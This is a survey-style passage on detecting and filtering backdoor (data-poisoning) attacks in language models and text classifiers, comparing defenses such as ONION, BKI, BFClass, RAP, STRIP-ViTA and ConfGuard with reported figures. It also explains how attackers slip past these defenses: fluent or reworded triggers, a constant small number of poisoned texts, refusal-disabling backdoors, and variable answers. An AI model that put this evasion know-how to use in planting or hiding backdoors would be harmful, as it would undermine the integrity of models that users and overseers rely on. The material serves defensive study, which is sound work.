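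An experiment with human readers suggests that a detector that judges naturalness may do poorly against a careful attacker. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) reports that participants saw five texts and had to pick the one with a trigger. For a backdoored model that masks personal information, they found an inserted sentence 97.1% of the time. After the attackers reworded the sentence to suit its context, the rate fell to 44.1%, while the attack remained about as effective. The lower rate is still above the 20% expected from guessing, but it is not enough for a filter that must let clean messages through.

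### Screening training data, and the cost per text

ONION needs only text as input, so a defender can run it on training examples as well as incoming messages. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) uses it this way, with a threshold of 0 because the data are unfamiliar.

False alarms can remove many clean texts from a training set. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reviews contain a rare trigger word, and the filter performs as it did in the BERT test by Qi and colleagues, where it found 76% of the triggers and deleted a word from 29% of clean texts. Discarding every review with a flagged word would remove 76 poisoned reviews and about 2,850 clean ones. Deleting only the flagged words would waste less data.

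One advantage of a training set over a single message is that the same trigger appears many times. According to *WeDef* (2022), BFClass collects suspicious words across the whole set with ELECTRA, a model trained to detect words that another model has swapped into a text. BFClass then narrows the list by checking which words tend to appear with a particular label, which doesn't depend on fluency.

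The computation needed for input screening grows roughly with the square of the text's length. A text of *n* words needs *n* + 1 perplexity calculations, and each calculation covers more words in a longer text. In the data of Yang and colleagues, an average tweet needs 18 calculations and an average film review needs 230. According to *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), the usual version of GPT-2 has 117 million parameters. If computation is proportional to parameters times words, screening the tweet with GPT-2 takes about a quarter of the computation that a chat model with 8 billion parameters needs to process it once. Screening the film review takes more than three times as much computation as the chat model needs to process it once.

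The calculations can run in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation. If GPT-2 were replaced with a model as large as the chat model, screening the film review would take about 230 times as much computation as reading it. Measuring the perplexity of the whole text takes only one calculation, but it doesn't show which words to delete.

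## Inserted text tied to one label or answer in the training data

A trigger that reads naturally in one review can still stand out when many reviews are compared. In Dai and Chen's film-review attack, the trigger sentence "I watched this 3D movie" is one a real reviewer might write. But every poisoned training review containing it had the attacker's target label, and genuine reviews that share a sentence rarely all have the same label. A model learns this kind of backdoor from the repeated pairing of a trigger with one label or answer, so the pairing has to be in the training data. Counting how often each word appears with each label can therefore expose fluent triggers that perplexity filters miss.

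A phrase that occurs in 100 reviews might be an actor's name or a popular expression, so it is suspicious only if it is linked to one label. Finding such a link normally requires labelled data from a particular task, while a perplexity filter needs only text.

### A score for lopsided words

Honest datasets also contain words that lean towards one label. In datasets that ask whether one sentence contradicts another, "nobody" and "never" come with the label "contradiction" so often that models learn to rely on them. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, treat a backdoor as a shortcut of this kind that somebody has planted, and look for it with a z-score:

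*z* = (*p̂* − *p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of training texts that contain the word, *p̂* is the share of those texts with a given label, and *p* is the share of all texts with that label. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so a *z* of 9 means that *p̂* and *p* differ by nine times that amount.

Suppose a dataset has two equally common labels, and a trigger appears in 100 texts, 95 of them with the target label. The gap is 0.45, a typical chance deviation is 0.05, and *z* is 9. An ordinary word such as "moving" might appear in 1,000 texts, 70% of them positive. Its gap is only 0.2, but a typical chance deviation is 0.0158, so *z* is about 12.6 and "moving" ranks above the trigger. Ranking words by *p̂* alone would put the trigger first, but it would also favour rare words that appear mostly with one label by chance. A word that is unrelated to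 the label and appears in five texts has a one in 16 chance of having the same label in all of them.

He and colleagues largely avoided this problem by testing a very heavy attack, with 20% of the training data poisoned. In SST-2, a set of 67,349 short film-review texts, that is about 13,500 texts. A trigger that appeared in all of them, always with one of two balanced labels, would score √13,500, or about 116. They discarded every text containing a word whose score was at least 18 standard deviations from the average. In eight tests, which inserted rare words or a sentence into texts from four datasets, this missed 0.0% of the poisoned texts. A version that also checks sentence structure cut the rare-word attack's success rate on SST-2 from 100% to 9.0%, the same as for a clean model.

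The share of clean texts that the word filter discarded ranged from 0% to 24.6%. It was highest in SST-2 with the trigger sentence "I watched this movie", probably because clean reviews often contain "this" and "movie". In the other datasets, with the trigger "no cross, no crown", the filter discarded at most 5.5%.

Common words in a trigger are also hard to flag when less of the data is poisoned. Suppose "movie" appears in 5,000 clean reviews, half of them positive, and an attacker adds 100 positive reviews with a trigger sentence that contains it. The score of "movie" rises only from 0 to 1.4. Counting pairs of adjacent words helps with trigger sentences, but not with single words inserted at random positions, because their neighbours change. On SST-2, He and colleagues found that filtering by word pairs cut attack success to 3.5% for the trigger sentence but left it at 100% for rare words.

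An attacker can also insert the trigger only into texts that already have the target label, so that no label is wrong. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, note that this kind of poisoning is stealthier but makes the pattern harder for the model to learn. A person checking for wrong labels would miss it, but the z-score would still detect it because it depends only on the pairing of trigger and label.

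### Evidence about the word itself

One way to separate "moving" from a trigger is to measure how strongly each word affects the trained model. An honest sentiment word is one piece of evidence among many, while a trigger has to outweigh the whole review. Chen and Dai (2020), in *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, used this difference against their own earlier attack. Their method, BKI, first trains an LSTM on the suspect data. An LSTM updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each word, and BKI adds two measurements:

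importance of a word = largest change in the hidden state when the LSTM reads the word + largest change in the final hidden state when BKI deletes the word

BKI keeps the five most important words in each text and groups them by word and label. It ranks each group by its average importance multiplied by a factor that depends on how often the word was selected. In a set of 25,000 reviews, this factor is about 11.1 for a word selected in 500 reviews and 4.3 for one selected in five, so a word that scores high in only a few reviews is unlikely to rank first. BKI then deletes every text whose five words include the top-ranked one.

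Chen and Dai tested six trigger sentences on each of four datasets, with poison rates of 2% to 4%. BKI removed at least 91% of the poisoned texts in every test, and at least 90% of the texts it removed were poisoned. Attack success fell from more than 92% to between 0% and 14.7%. For the trigger "time flies like an arrow", BKI usually identified the poisoned texts by the word "flies".

BKI always picks a word, even when the data is clean. In those cases, it removed 0.9% to 6.9% of the texts, and accuracy on newsgroup posts fell from 81.6% to 78.6%. It also assumes there is only one backdoor, so an attack with several independent triggers would require several rounds.

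BFClass starts from words that look foreign to their text. Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021), in *BFClass*, used ELECTRA, the model trained to spot swapped words, to pick the most suspicious token in each training text. They then counted how often each word was the pick among texts with the same label, and flagged the word if the count exceeded

*N* × (0.0015 + 0.092*ρ*)

where *N* is the number of training texts and *ρ* is the share of them that contain the word. In 42,500 film reviews, the trigger "director" was the pick in 393 reviews with the same label, against a threshold of 282. The word "the" was the pick 713 times, but its threshold was 3,679 because it appears in most reviews.

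The experiment used five triggers at a time, all ordinary words such as "director", "golf" and "girl", and inserted each into 1% of the training texts. BFClass found every trigger in three datasets without flagging any harmless word. In its last step, it deletes texts where ELECTRA picked a trigger, or where removing the trigger changes the poisoned model's label. This removed 95% to 97% of the poisoned texts. On film reviews, attack success fell from 94.9% to 16.2%, about the same as for a model trained without poisoned texts.

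The two detection steps together gave a perfect list, but Li and colleagues also ran them separately. With label counts alone, fewer than 2% of the flagged words were triggers, which is the same problem as with the word "moving", on a large scale. With ELECTRA alone, fewer than 5% were triggers.

ELECTRA needs only text to make its picks, so that step should also work for translation or question answering. BKI's importance measure doesn't use labels either, although other kinds of model would need a different formula. The label counts don't work for those tasks, and neither does BFClass's final check, which needs a label that can change.

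### Clustering whole texts

CUBE, Cui and colleagues' method, works on whole texts instead of words. It groups the training texts by the internal vectors that a model computes for them and removes the outliers. The idea is that poisoned texts get their label for a different reason from clean ones, so their vectors should be separate from those of clean texts. CUBE can run on any task for which a model produces vectors, but it works only if the poisoned texts form a distinct group.

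CUBE may do little to stop an attack when few of the training texts are poisoned. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) tested it on SST-2 with a poison rate of 0.3%. A word-level attack succeeded 52.8% of the time without a defence and 47.7% after CUBE. In the 6,920-text version of SST-2 that Cui and colleagues use, 0.3% is about 21 texts.

Poisoned texts don't always form a separate group, even when there are many of them. When He and colleagues poisoned 20% of the data, an older clustering method caught essentially every text with inserted rare words in a set of question-and-passage pairs, but missed more than 99% of them in news articles and in posts that might be offensive. A method can therefore be task-agnostic in the sense that it runs on every task, but still detect poisoned texts reliably on only some of them.

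Free-text answers are difficult for CUBE too. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) applied it to WebQA, a dataset of short factual questions, and found many clean examples in the wrong group. The clusters had negative silhouette scores, meaning examples were on average closer to another cluster than to their own.

### What takes the place of the label

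Instruction data consists of requests and written answers, so the attacker's target is often a kind of answer. When the input contained "pls", the models that Hughes and colleagues built complied instead of refusing, answered "safe" instead of "unsafe", or used a hostile tone instead of a neutral one. A defender could get labels for such data by having a classifier mark each answer, for example as a refusal or not.

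How well this works depends on how common the attacker's kind of answer is. If the trigger always comes with that kind of answer, the z-score simplifies to

*z* = √(*n*(1 − *p*)/*p*)

These made-up cases all have 100 examples with the trigger:

| Attacker's answer | Share of all answers (*p*) | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| One of two balanced labels | 50% | 10 |
| Compliance, in a general instruction dataset | 90% | 3.3 |
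| Compliance, counting only harmful requests, half of them refused | 50% | 10 |
| Gibberish | 0.01% | 1,000 |

Compliance is so common in ordinary instruction data that a phrase that triggers it barely stands out. Counting only harmful requests solves this, but the defender then has to know which behaviour to look for. Varying the trigger's wording weakens the score further because it splits the count among several phrases. Hughes and colleagues trained some models on prompts with phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then used "Joe Biden" as the trigger, although that name never appeared in the training data.

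The RFTC detector does not require a kind of answer to be defined in advance. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* tests it on translation data in which poisoned answers contain an extra sentence, such as "Get out of my way!" A small reference model first translates each input. RFTC then splits the dataset's answer into sentences and checks how many of the word pairs in each sentence also occur in the reference translation. It flags the answer as suspicious if any sentence has too little overlap.

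The reference model also makes mistakes, so many suspicious answers are clean. RFTC therefore converts the suspicious answers into word-frequency vectors that give more weight to distinctive words, then clusters the vectors. Answers that share the attacker's sentence form tight clusters, while clean answers are spread out because they are about different things. RFTC keeps the loosest cluster and discards the others.

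The same experiments include two other detectors. GraCeFul, the method from *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples*, computes how training on each example would change part of the model, clusters these changes, and treats the smaller cluster as poison. The BERTScore method rewrites each input and checks how much a backdoored model's output changes. The table gives results for inserted rare words in two samples of 10,000 translations, with a poison rate of 1%:

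| Detector | Poison caught, IWSLT2017 | Clean examples flagged | Poison caught, WMT18 | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFTC | 98.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| GraCeFul | 49.3% | 2.3% | 83.8% | 4.3% |
| BERTScore method | 40.0% | 53.7% | 28.8% | 45.1% |

RFTC reduced attack success to zero, but GraCeFul reduced it only from 82.0% to 78.8% on IWSLT2017. On the full datasets, ONION with a threshold of 0 caught all the poisoned examples but also flagged 76.5% and 85.4% of the clean ones.

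RFTC's developers ran these tests themselves, and independent tests are scarce. According to Reese and colleagues, the TrojAI programme did not cover the search for poisoned data. RFTC also requires a trustworthy reference model for each task, though one with less than a tenth as many parameters as the model being trained was enough. Most importantly, it requires the attacker's text to repeat. Harmful answers to 100 different requests may have no sentence in common, so the first step could flag them and the second could still group them with the honest answers.

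If the training data is unavailable, an auditor can look for repetition in the finished model's answers instead of extracting memorised poison. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, study attacks in which a whole task, such as writing a short verse, acts as the trigger. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 clean examples plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones, whose answers mention something the attacker chose. Their audit compares the tuned model with its original version on 141 candidate tasks and selects the three where the two models' predictions differ most. It then raises an alarm if any string of one to six words appears in at least 60% of the tuned model's answers but never in the original model's.

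Sun and colleagues tested 216 poisoned models and report that detection closely tracked attack strength, with few false alarms on clean models. The original model's answers serve as the baseline for unpoisoned behavior, as overall label frequencies do in a z-score. The audit requires access to that original model and a list of candidate tasks that includes the attacked one.

### When the number of poisoned examples stays the same

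Several of these methods become weaker as datasets grow, because the attacker doesn't need to add poisoned text in proportion. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size. These made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success.

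A detector that expects a certain poison rate will therefore fail on a large enough dataset. Li and colleagues point out that someone reading a few random texts can catch an attacker who poisons too much. A rate of 5% means one poisoned text in 20, while 0.00016% means about one in 625,000. The threshold in BFClass has a similar weakness, because it cannot fall below 0.15% of the training texts. That is 64 texts in a set of 42,500, but 1,500 in a set of a million, where BFClass would miss a trigger in 250 texts. Li and colleagues estimated the threshold on a single dataset, so they could not tell whether an attack needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of examples. Souly and colleagues studied language models, not the classifiers that BFClass protects, so the constant number may not apply exactly to classifiers.

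Clustering can fail even with many poisoned examples. He and colleagues poisoned 1,000 of 100,000 question-and-passage pairs (1%), and the older clustering method missed 99.3% of them. The z-score filter missed only 0.4% but also discarded 20.6% of the clean examples. The trigger was a grammatical pattern, not inserted text, but the comparison suggests that counting words can work when the poisoned group is too small for clustering to detect.

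The z-score also becomes less useful for finding triggers as the dataset grows. If the dataset becomes ten times larger and the poison stays the same, the trigger from the first example still scores 9, while "moving" now appears in 10,000 texts and scores 40. Dataset size should affect BKI less, because its ranking depends mainly on how strongly a word affects the model. In a set of a million texts, its frequency factor for a word selected 250 times is only 27% below the maximum. But BKI needs a trained model and has to process each text again for every word it deletes, which would take a huge amount of compute for a web-scale corpus.

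A detector can still count how often a string comes with a rare kind of answer. The simplified z-score depends on the number of triggered examples and the frequency of the answer, but not on the size of the dataset. If 0.01% of passages are gibberish, a string that occurs 250 times and is always followed by gibberish scores about 1,600. A string that occurs only once, just before a garbled web page, would score 100, so the detector also needs a minimum count. Real corpora contain many garbled pages, some with the same boilerplate text, so even a string with a high score would need to be checked. This method works only if the attacker wants a rare kind of answer. If a backdoor makes a model help with requests it should refuse, the answers look normal unless the detector also considers the requests.

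Because an attack needs a constant number of poisoned texts, a filter should be judged by how many it misses rather than the percentage it removes. In He and colleagues' SST-2 test with an inserted sentence, clustering identified more than 97% of the poisoned texts, yet the attack still succeeded 100% of the time after filtering and retraining. About 13,500 texts were poisoned, so missing 2.5% left nearly 340. Conversely, Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few for their gibberish backdoor, so a filter that removed just 150 of 250 might have stopped it. An attacker who expects such a filter can plant more documents, but each extra copy makes the trigger easier to detect by counting.

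## Inserted text that overrides the rest of the input

Most insertion attacks need one trigger to produce the attacker's target output in almost any text, even a long review in which all the other words point to a different label. A defender can therefore test for a trigger by changing the words around it, even if the few poisoned examples that taught it are hard to find in a huge training set. The output should stay the same if it depends only on the trigger, whereas the output for a clean text should change or become less certain.

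Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed in *RAP* that a trigger can override the rest of a text. They trained a backdoored classifier on Amazon reviews with "cf" as the trigger, then inserted "cf" into strings of 200 random words. The model classified 99.56% of these strings as positive.

### Replacing most of the words

This kind of test began with images. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, overlaid other pictures on a suspicious image and checked whether the classifier's answer became less certain. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, extended the method to text and sound and called it STRIP-ViTA. For each incoming text, it works as follows:

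1. Make *N* copies of the text (100 in the main tests).
2. Replace 70% of the words in each copy, chosen at random, with the most distinctive words from a randomly chosen clean text.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and calculate the entropy of its class probabilities, which is high when the classifier is unsure.
4. Average the entropies, and flag the original text if the average is at or below a set boundary.

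The average is

*H* = −(1/*N*) Σₙ Σᵢ *y*ₙᵢ log₂ *y*ₙᵢ

where *y*ₙᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to class *i* for copy *n*. With two classes, the entropy of one copy is 1 if both classes are equally likely and close to 0 if the classifier is nearly certain. Here is an invented example with four copies of each text:

| Copy | Clean review, probability of "positive" | Entropy | Review with trigger, probability of "positive" | Entropy |
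|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| Average | | 0.83 | | 0.12 |

STRIP-ViTA would flag only the review with the trigger if the boundary were 0.29, about the value Gao and colleagues used in one film-review test.

The formula measures how unsure the classifier is about each copy, not whether the copies get different labels. If a clean review's copies alternated between 99% positive and 99% negative, their average entropy would be only 0.08, and STRIP-ViTA would flag the review even though the label kept changing.

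STRIP-ViTA needs the class probabilities and a set of clean texts, but not the trigger or the target. The defender sets the entropy boundary using only clean texts, by choosing what share of them the detector may wrongly reject, such as 3%. For tasks with two classes, Gao and colleagues improved the method by taking the replacement words only from texts of the class opposite to the prediction. On film reviews, with a 3% false alarm rate, this cut the share of triggered texts the detector missed from 10.3% to 2.05%.

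The miss rate rises quickly as the allowed false alarm rate falls. At 1% false alarms, the improved method missed 7.1% of the triggered film reviews. In a second task, which sorted consumer complaints into ten categories, it missed 19.6% with an LSTM and 6.1% with a convolutional network, which reads short stretches of text at a time.

These triggers had seven words for the film reviews and ten for the complaints, which makes them easier to detect. If STRIP-ViTA replaces 70% of the words, at least one word of a seven-word trigger survives in about 92% of copies, but a one-word trigger survives in only 30%. In the example above, a one-word trigger would raise the average entropy from 0.12 to about 0.62, well above the boundary. Yang and colleagues make this criticism and add that the best share of words to replace depends on text length.

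An attacker can evade STRIP without weakening the attack. STRIP missed many of the one-word triggers that Yang and colleagues planted in BERT, even though those triggers succeeded more than 95% of the time. Gao and colleagues argue that an attacker who weakens the trigger to avoid detection gives up the attack's main advantage, and their own one-word trigger succeeded only 69.86% of the time.

### Adding one trained word

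RAP, the detector that Yang and colleagues built, leaves the text as it is and adds one word at the start. The defender first picks a label to protect, such as "not spam" in a spam filter, because an attacker is likely to target it. The defender also picks a rare word and trains its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. The rest of the model stays the same. The training uses clean texts with the protected label and minimises the average of

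max(0, *c*_low − *d*) + max(0, *d* − *c*_up)

where *d* is the fall in the protected label's probability when the word is added. This pushes the fall into the range between *c*_low and *c*_up. The upper limit is there because a word that is too strong might also overcome the trigger.

When the model assigns the protected label to a new text, RAP adds the word and runs the model again. Suppose RAP flags a text if the label's probability falls by less than 0.1. If the probability of "not spam" falls from 0.95 to 0.72 for a clean message, the fall is 0.23 and the message passes. If it falls only from 0.999 to 0.997 for another message, RAP flags that message because something in it is keeping the probability high despite the added word.

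Yang and colleagues compared RAP with their version of STRIP on BERT classifiers, using a single trigger word or sentence per text. They set both detectors to reject 1% of the clean texts used for calibration. The table gives the share of triggered texts that each detector missed:

| Dataset | Rare word, STRIP | Rare word, RAP | Fixed sentence, STRIP | Fixed sentence, RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.88% | 0.20% | 27.78% | 1.35% |
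| Yelp reviews | 31.38% | 0.00% | 31.02% | 0.07% |
| Amazon reviews | 5.08% | 0.01% | 1.37% | 0.00% |
| Twitter posts | 10.75% | 0.00% | 29.85% | 0.03% |
| Jigsaw comments | 72.84% | 0.00% | 82.81% | 0.08% |

RAP did worse in one case outside this table. When the attacker changed only the trigger word's embedding, RAP missed 9.67% of triggered Jigsaw comments, while STRIP missed 68.82%. RAP still worked when the user fine-tuned the backdoored model on clean data, missing between 0% and 8.86%. It runs the model only twice per text, while STRIP runs it once for every copy of the text.

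Getting these results requires more access to the model and more knowledge of the task than STRIP-ViTA does. The defender must be able to edit the model, which most hosted services don't allow. Choosing the label is easy for a spam filter but not for a news topic classifier. For news topics, the defender could train one word per topic and use the one that matches the model's prediction, which would still take two runs per text. This approach doesn't work for question answering because the possible answers change with every passage.

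Yang and colleagues expected attackers to respond by training the model to be more stable on clean texts, so that the added word would affect clean and triggered inputs alike. Within a year, *Backdoor Attack against NLP models with Robustness-Aware Perturbation defense* (2022) described an attack aimed at RAP.

### The same dominance inside the model

A defender with access to the model's internals can look for the dominant word directly. Models such as BERT process text with attention heads. In each head, each token's weights over the tokens in the text sum to 1, and the head takes more information from tokens that receive larger weights. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) looked for heads in which many tokens have their largest weight on the same token. In a review that begins "Brilliant over-acting by Lesley Ann Warren", one head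 focused on "brilliant". When they added the trigger "entirely", the head focused on the trigger instead.

They call this change attention drift. It was clearest in heads that normally focus on punctuation and the markers at the start and end of a text. Depending on the dataset, 80% to 93% of backdoored models had drift in these heads, compared with at most 1% of clean models. In heads that normally focus on other neutral tokens, 81% to 91% of backdoored models had drift, but so did 12% to 28% of clean models.

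Drift explains only part of how these backdoors work. When Lyu and colleagues disabled all the drifting heads, accuracy on triggered texts rose by 22 to 32 percentage points. Before that, the triggers had succeeded at least 96.8% of the time, so most triggered texts still got the wrong label. The triggers evidently affect the output by other routes too.

Their detector, AttenTD, scans a finished sentiment classifier without knowing the trigger:

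1. Insert each of 5,486 neutral words into a fixed set of 80 clean reviews, and keep the words that change the label of at least 90% of them.
2. Combine the five most effective words into candidate phrases.
3. Insert each candidate again and check whether attention drifts to it.
4. Call the model backdoored if any candidate causes drift.

AttenTD classified 94% to 97% of the models correctly on four review datasets. But Lyu and colleagues also chose their triggers from a list of neutral words, so the search was more likely to include the right words than if an attacker had used a name or a made-up string. An attacker can also manipulate the attention itself. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* presents an attack that trains selected heads to focus on the trigger, and reports similar measurements of attention focus in the resulting models and other backdoored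 ones.

Attribution scores measure a word's influence more directly. They divide responsibility for a prediction among the input words by tracing it backwards through the model. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes AttDef, which uses these scores to filter incoming text. ELECTRA first picks out texts that look altered. AttDef then computes the attribution scores, replaces every word that scores above a threshold with a neutral placeholder, and runs the classifier again.

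The table gives the average fall in attack success, in percentage points, for AttDef and ONION:

| Dataset | Average words per text | All attacks, AttDef | All attacks, ONION | Fixed sentence, AttDef | Fixed sentence, ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 19 | 50.7 | 44.9 | 22.6 | 3.8 |
| OLID tweets | 25 | 24.4 | 63.5 | 30.5 | 45.2 |
| AG News articles | 32 | 66.9 | 68.9 | 59.5 | 32.1 |
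| IMDB film reviews | 228 | 51.3 | 0.1 | 87.4 | 0.2 |

AttDef's advantage over ONION is greatest on long reviews, where removing one word hardly changes the perplexity that ONION measures. AttDef was also about three times as fast on average, because it needs one forward and one backward pass through the classifier instead of a separate perplexity calculation for every word. On average, about half of the attacks still succeeded against AttDef.

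AttDef's weak result on tweets seems to come partly from the number of triggers. Each attacked tweet contained three trigger words, and each word may have received only part of the attribution for the prediction. With only one trigger, AttDef reduced attack success by 60.7 points, still less than ONION's 69.0. Li and colleagues suspect that attribution scores are also unreliable for rare tokens.

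If AttDef can also use the training data, it lists words that often have high scores with the same label. This increased the average drop in attack success to 80 points, compared with 23 for BFClass. However, only 16% of the words on AttDef's lists were triggers, and accuracy on clean texts fell by 2.9 points.

### Decisive honest words and thresholds that don't transfer

A single word in a clean text can also determine the classifier's prediction, as "dreadful" might in a short film review or "mortgage" in a complaint that is being categorized. AttDef would then give that word a high score and might mask it. Without the initial ELECTRA check, AttDef lowered accuracy on clean SST-2 texts by 7.4 points on average, compared with 1.9 on the much longer IMDB reviews. Short reviews give the classifier fewer other words to use, but length can't fully explain the difference, because accuracy on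 tweets fell by less than 2 points.

ELECTRA's check fixed most of the problem on SST-2, where it passed 76% of clean texts without further changes. It was far less useful on tweets and IMDB reviews, where it marked 74% and 93% of clean texts as suspicious.

STRIP-ViTA replaces a lone decisive word in 70% of the copies, so it is less likely to raise a false alarm over such a word in a clean text, but it also misses lone triggers. RAP keeps the whole text, so both decisive words and triggers stay in place. To avoid false alarms, it relies on its trained word, which must be strong enough to shift the classifier's output even on clean texts with a very clear label. In tests by Yang and colleagues, RAP wrongly rejected between 0.7% and 1.6% of clean texts.

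Some clean texts still look like attacks. Gao and colleagues planted ten triggers in one complaint classifier, each with a different target, and found a few clean complaints with extremely low entropy. To keep false alarms at 0.5% or 1%, they had to set the entropy threshold below the values for these complaints, and the detector then missed many texts with certain triggers. At 5% false alarms, it missed fewer than 3% for every trigger.

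The entropy boundary depends on the model and the task. At a 3% false-alarm rate, it was 0.293 for film reviews with an LSTM, 0.594 for complaints with an LSTM and 0.531 for complaints with a convolutional network. One reason is that entropy can reach 3.32 with the ten complaint classes but only 1 with the two film-review classes. Models also differ in how confident they are, and texts differ in how much of their meaning survives the replacements. If a defender used the film-review boundary on the complaint LSTM, the detector would miss at least 36.9% of triggered texts. Using the complaint LSTM's boundary on film reviews would reject more than 5% of clean reviews.

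AttenTD has the same problem even within one task. Lyu and colleagues required 40% of the tokens to focus on the same word for three review datasets, but lowered this to 15% for SST-2 because its texts are shorter. An LSTM without attention heads has no attention drift to measure, so the detector would need a different sign of a backdoor.

The procedure for setting a threshold from clean texts does transfer. It takes little work for STRIP-ViTA and RAP, but the defender has to repeat it for each new task and model.

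### Text that a model generates with unusual confidence

A chat model has no short list of classes whose probabilities a defender could average. Rewriting each prompt 100 times and comparing the replies would also be slow, and two normal replies may differ in wording but not in meaning. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead checks the reply for sequence lock, the steady high confidence mentioned earlier, and treats it as the sign of an attack.

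They attribute this confidence to repetition during training. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 examples with the same answer and training goes through the data three times, the model sees that answer 3,000 times and each clean answer three times. A clean reply also has points where several next words would be reasonable, which lowers the probability of the most likely one.

ConfGuard counts how many tokens in a row have a top probability above 0.99. A token at or below 0.99 resets the count to zero. If the count exceeds 10, ConfGuard stops the reply and raises an alarm. The method needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step, not the trigger, the target, a clean model or examples from the task.

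A calculation illustrates why the method can work. Suppose each token in an honest reply independently has a 60% chance of passing the 0.99 threshold. All 11 tokens in a given stretch would then pass about 0.4% of the time. If the chance were 90%, as it might be in very predictable text, all 11 would pass about 31% of the time.

Wang and colleagues tested three open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. The triggers were rare words, a sentence structure and three writing styles. In the main test, the target was a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. The table gives the average share of attacks caught, followed by the share of clean prompts that caused false alarms:

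| Model | SIQA, social questions | UltraChat, general chat | CommonsenseQA, factual and everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |

The detector catches rare-word and writing-style triggers about equally well because it never examines the prompt. This is an advantage over perplexity filters, although the comparison with ONION may be unfair, since ONION stopped only 3.6% of the rare-word attacks on SIQA, far below its results in other studies.

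ConfGuard also adds almost no delay. It raised the average response time from 5.42 seconds to 5.44, while ONION raised it to 10.94 and CleanGen, which checks each token against a second language model, raised it to 13.12. But ConfGuard raises an alarm only after the model has generated at least 11 suspicious tokens. A service that displays or executes text as the model generates it would have to hold back those tokens to block all of the attacker's text.

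Requiring every token to pass the threshold helps limit false alarms. Wang and colleagues also tried using the combined probability of the tokens in the window, so that very high probabilities for some tokens can make up for a lower one. This version caught about as many attacks, but on Llama it raised the false alarm rate from 1.7% to 5.2% for SIQA and from 5.3% to 11.3% for UltraChat.

### Confident replies that nobody planted

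A chat model should also be very confident when a user asks for a famous speech, a software licence or the standard opening of a web page. Wang and colleagues tested a mild form of this problem by running ConfGuard on 2,000 examples from the training data. Average false-alarm rates were between 0.6% and 9.0%, depending on the dataset and target, except in one setting, where the rate was 32.4%. They conclude that memorisation does not affect the detector.

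That conclusion goes too far, because the models had seen these examples only two to five times during fine-tuning, whereas a popular licence may appear many thousands of times in pretraining data. Wang and colleagues themselves suspect memorisation in Qwen, whose false-alarm rate on CommonsenseQA reached 60.1% in the worst setting. They suggest that Qwen had already been trained on that dataset or similar text, which made it more confident in its answers to clean inputs.

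Short replies probably helped as well. For the two question datasets, the clean training answers were short sentences that only named the chosen option, so they had little room for 11 confident tokens in a row. UltraChat is closer to normal use, but the tests stopped every reply after 50 tokens. If each stretch of 50 tokens independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a 500-token reply has about a 40% chance.

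Raising the thresholds reduces false alarms but can cause the detector to miss attacks. The best minimum length was about 14 tokens for SIQA and UltraChat and about 9 for CommonsenseQA, so these settings also need adjusting for each use. A service could ignore high-confidence passages that match a list of known quotations and licences, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

### Answers that vary and triggers that need a context

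ConfGuard depends on a fixed target that is long enough to fill its window. A backdoor that changes a moderation model's answer from "unsafe" to "safe" needs only a one-word target, which is too short. ConfGuard also looks for unusually predictable output, but the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted makes the model's output much less predictable.

Backdoors that switch off refusals are a more serious gap. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, distinguish them from attacks with fixed outputs. Each harmful request gets its own answer, with the usual points where several next tokens are plausible, so there may be no long run of confident tokens. Wang and colleagues counted an attack only if the reply contained the whole target sentence, so their detection rates don't cover these backdoors.

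On CommonsenseQA, ConfGuard also caught fewer attacks at low poison rates, and detection approached 100% only when about 15% of the data was poisoned. The replies it missed still contained the full target, so those attacks had worked, but the model generated the target with less confidence.

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi et al., 2026) criticises ConfGuard on two grounds. The first is that it is impractical for searches over large vocabularies, but ConfGuard doesn't search a vocabulary. The second, that one trigger may have several possible answers, is stronger. Still, a handful of fixed answers might not be enough to evade ConfGuard. If the model chooses between two memorised sentences, its confidence may drop at the first word where they differ and then stay high to the end. The attacker would then have to vary the wording throughout.

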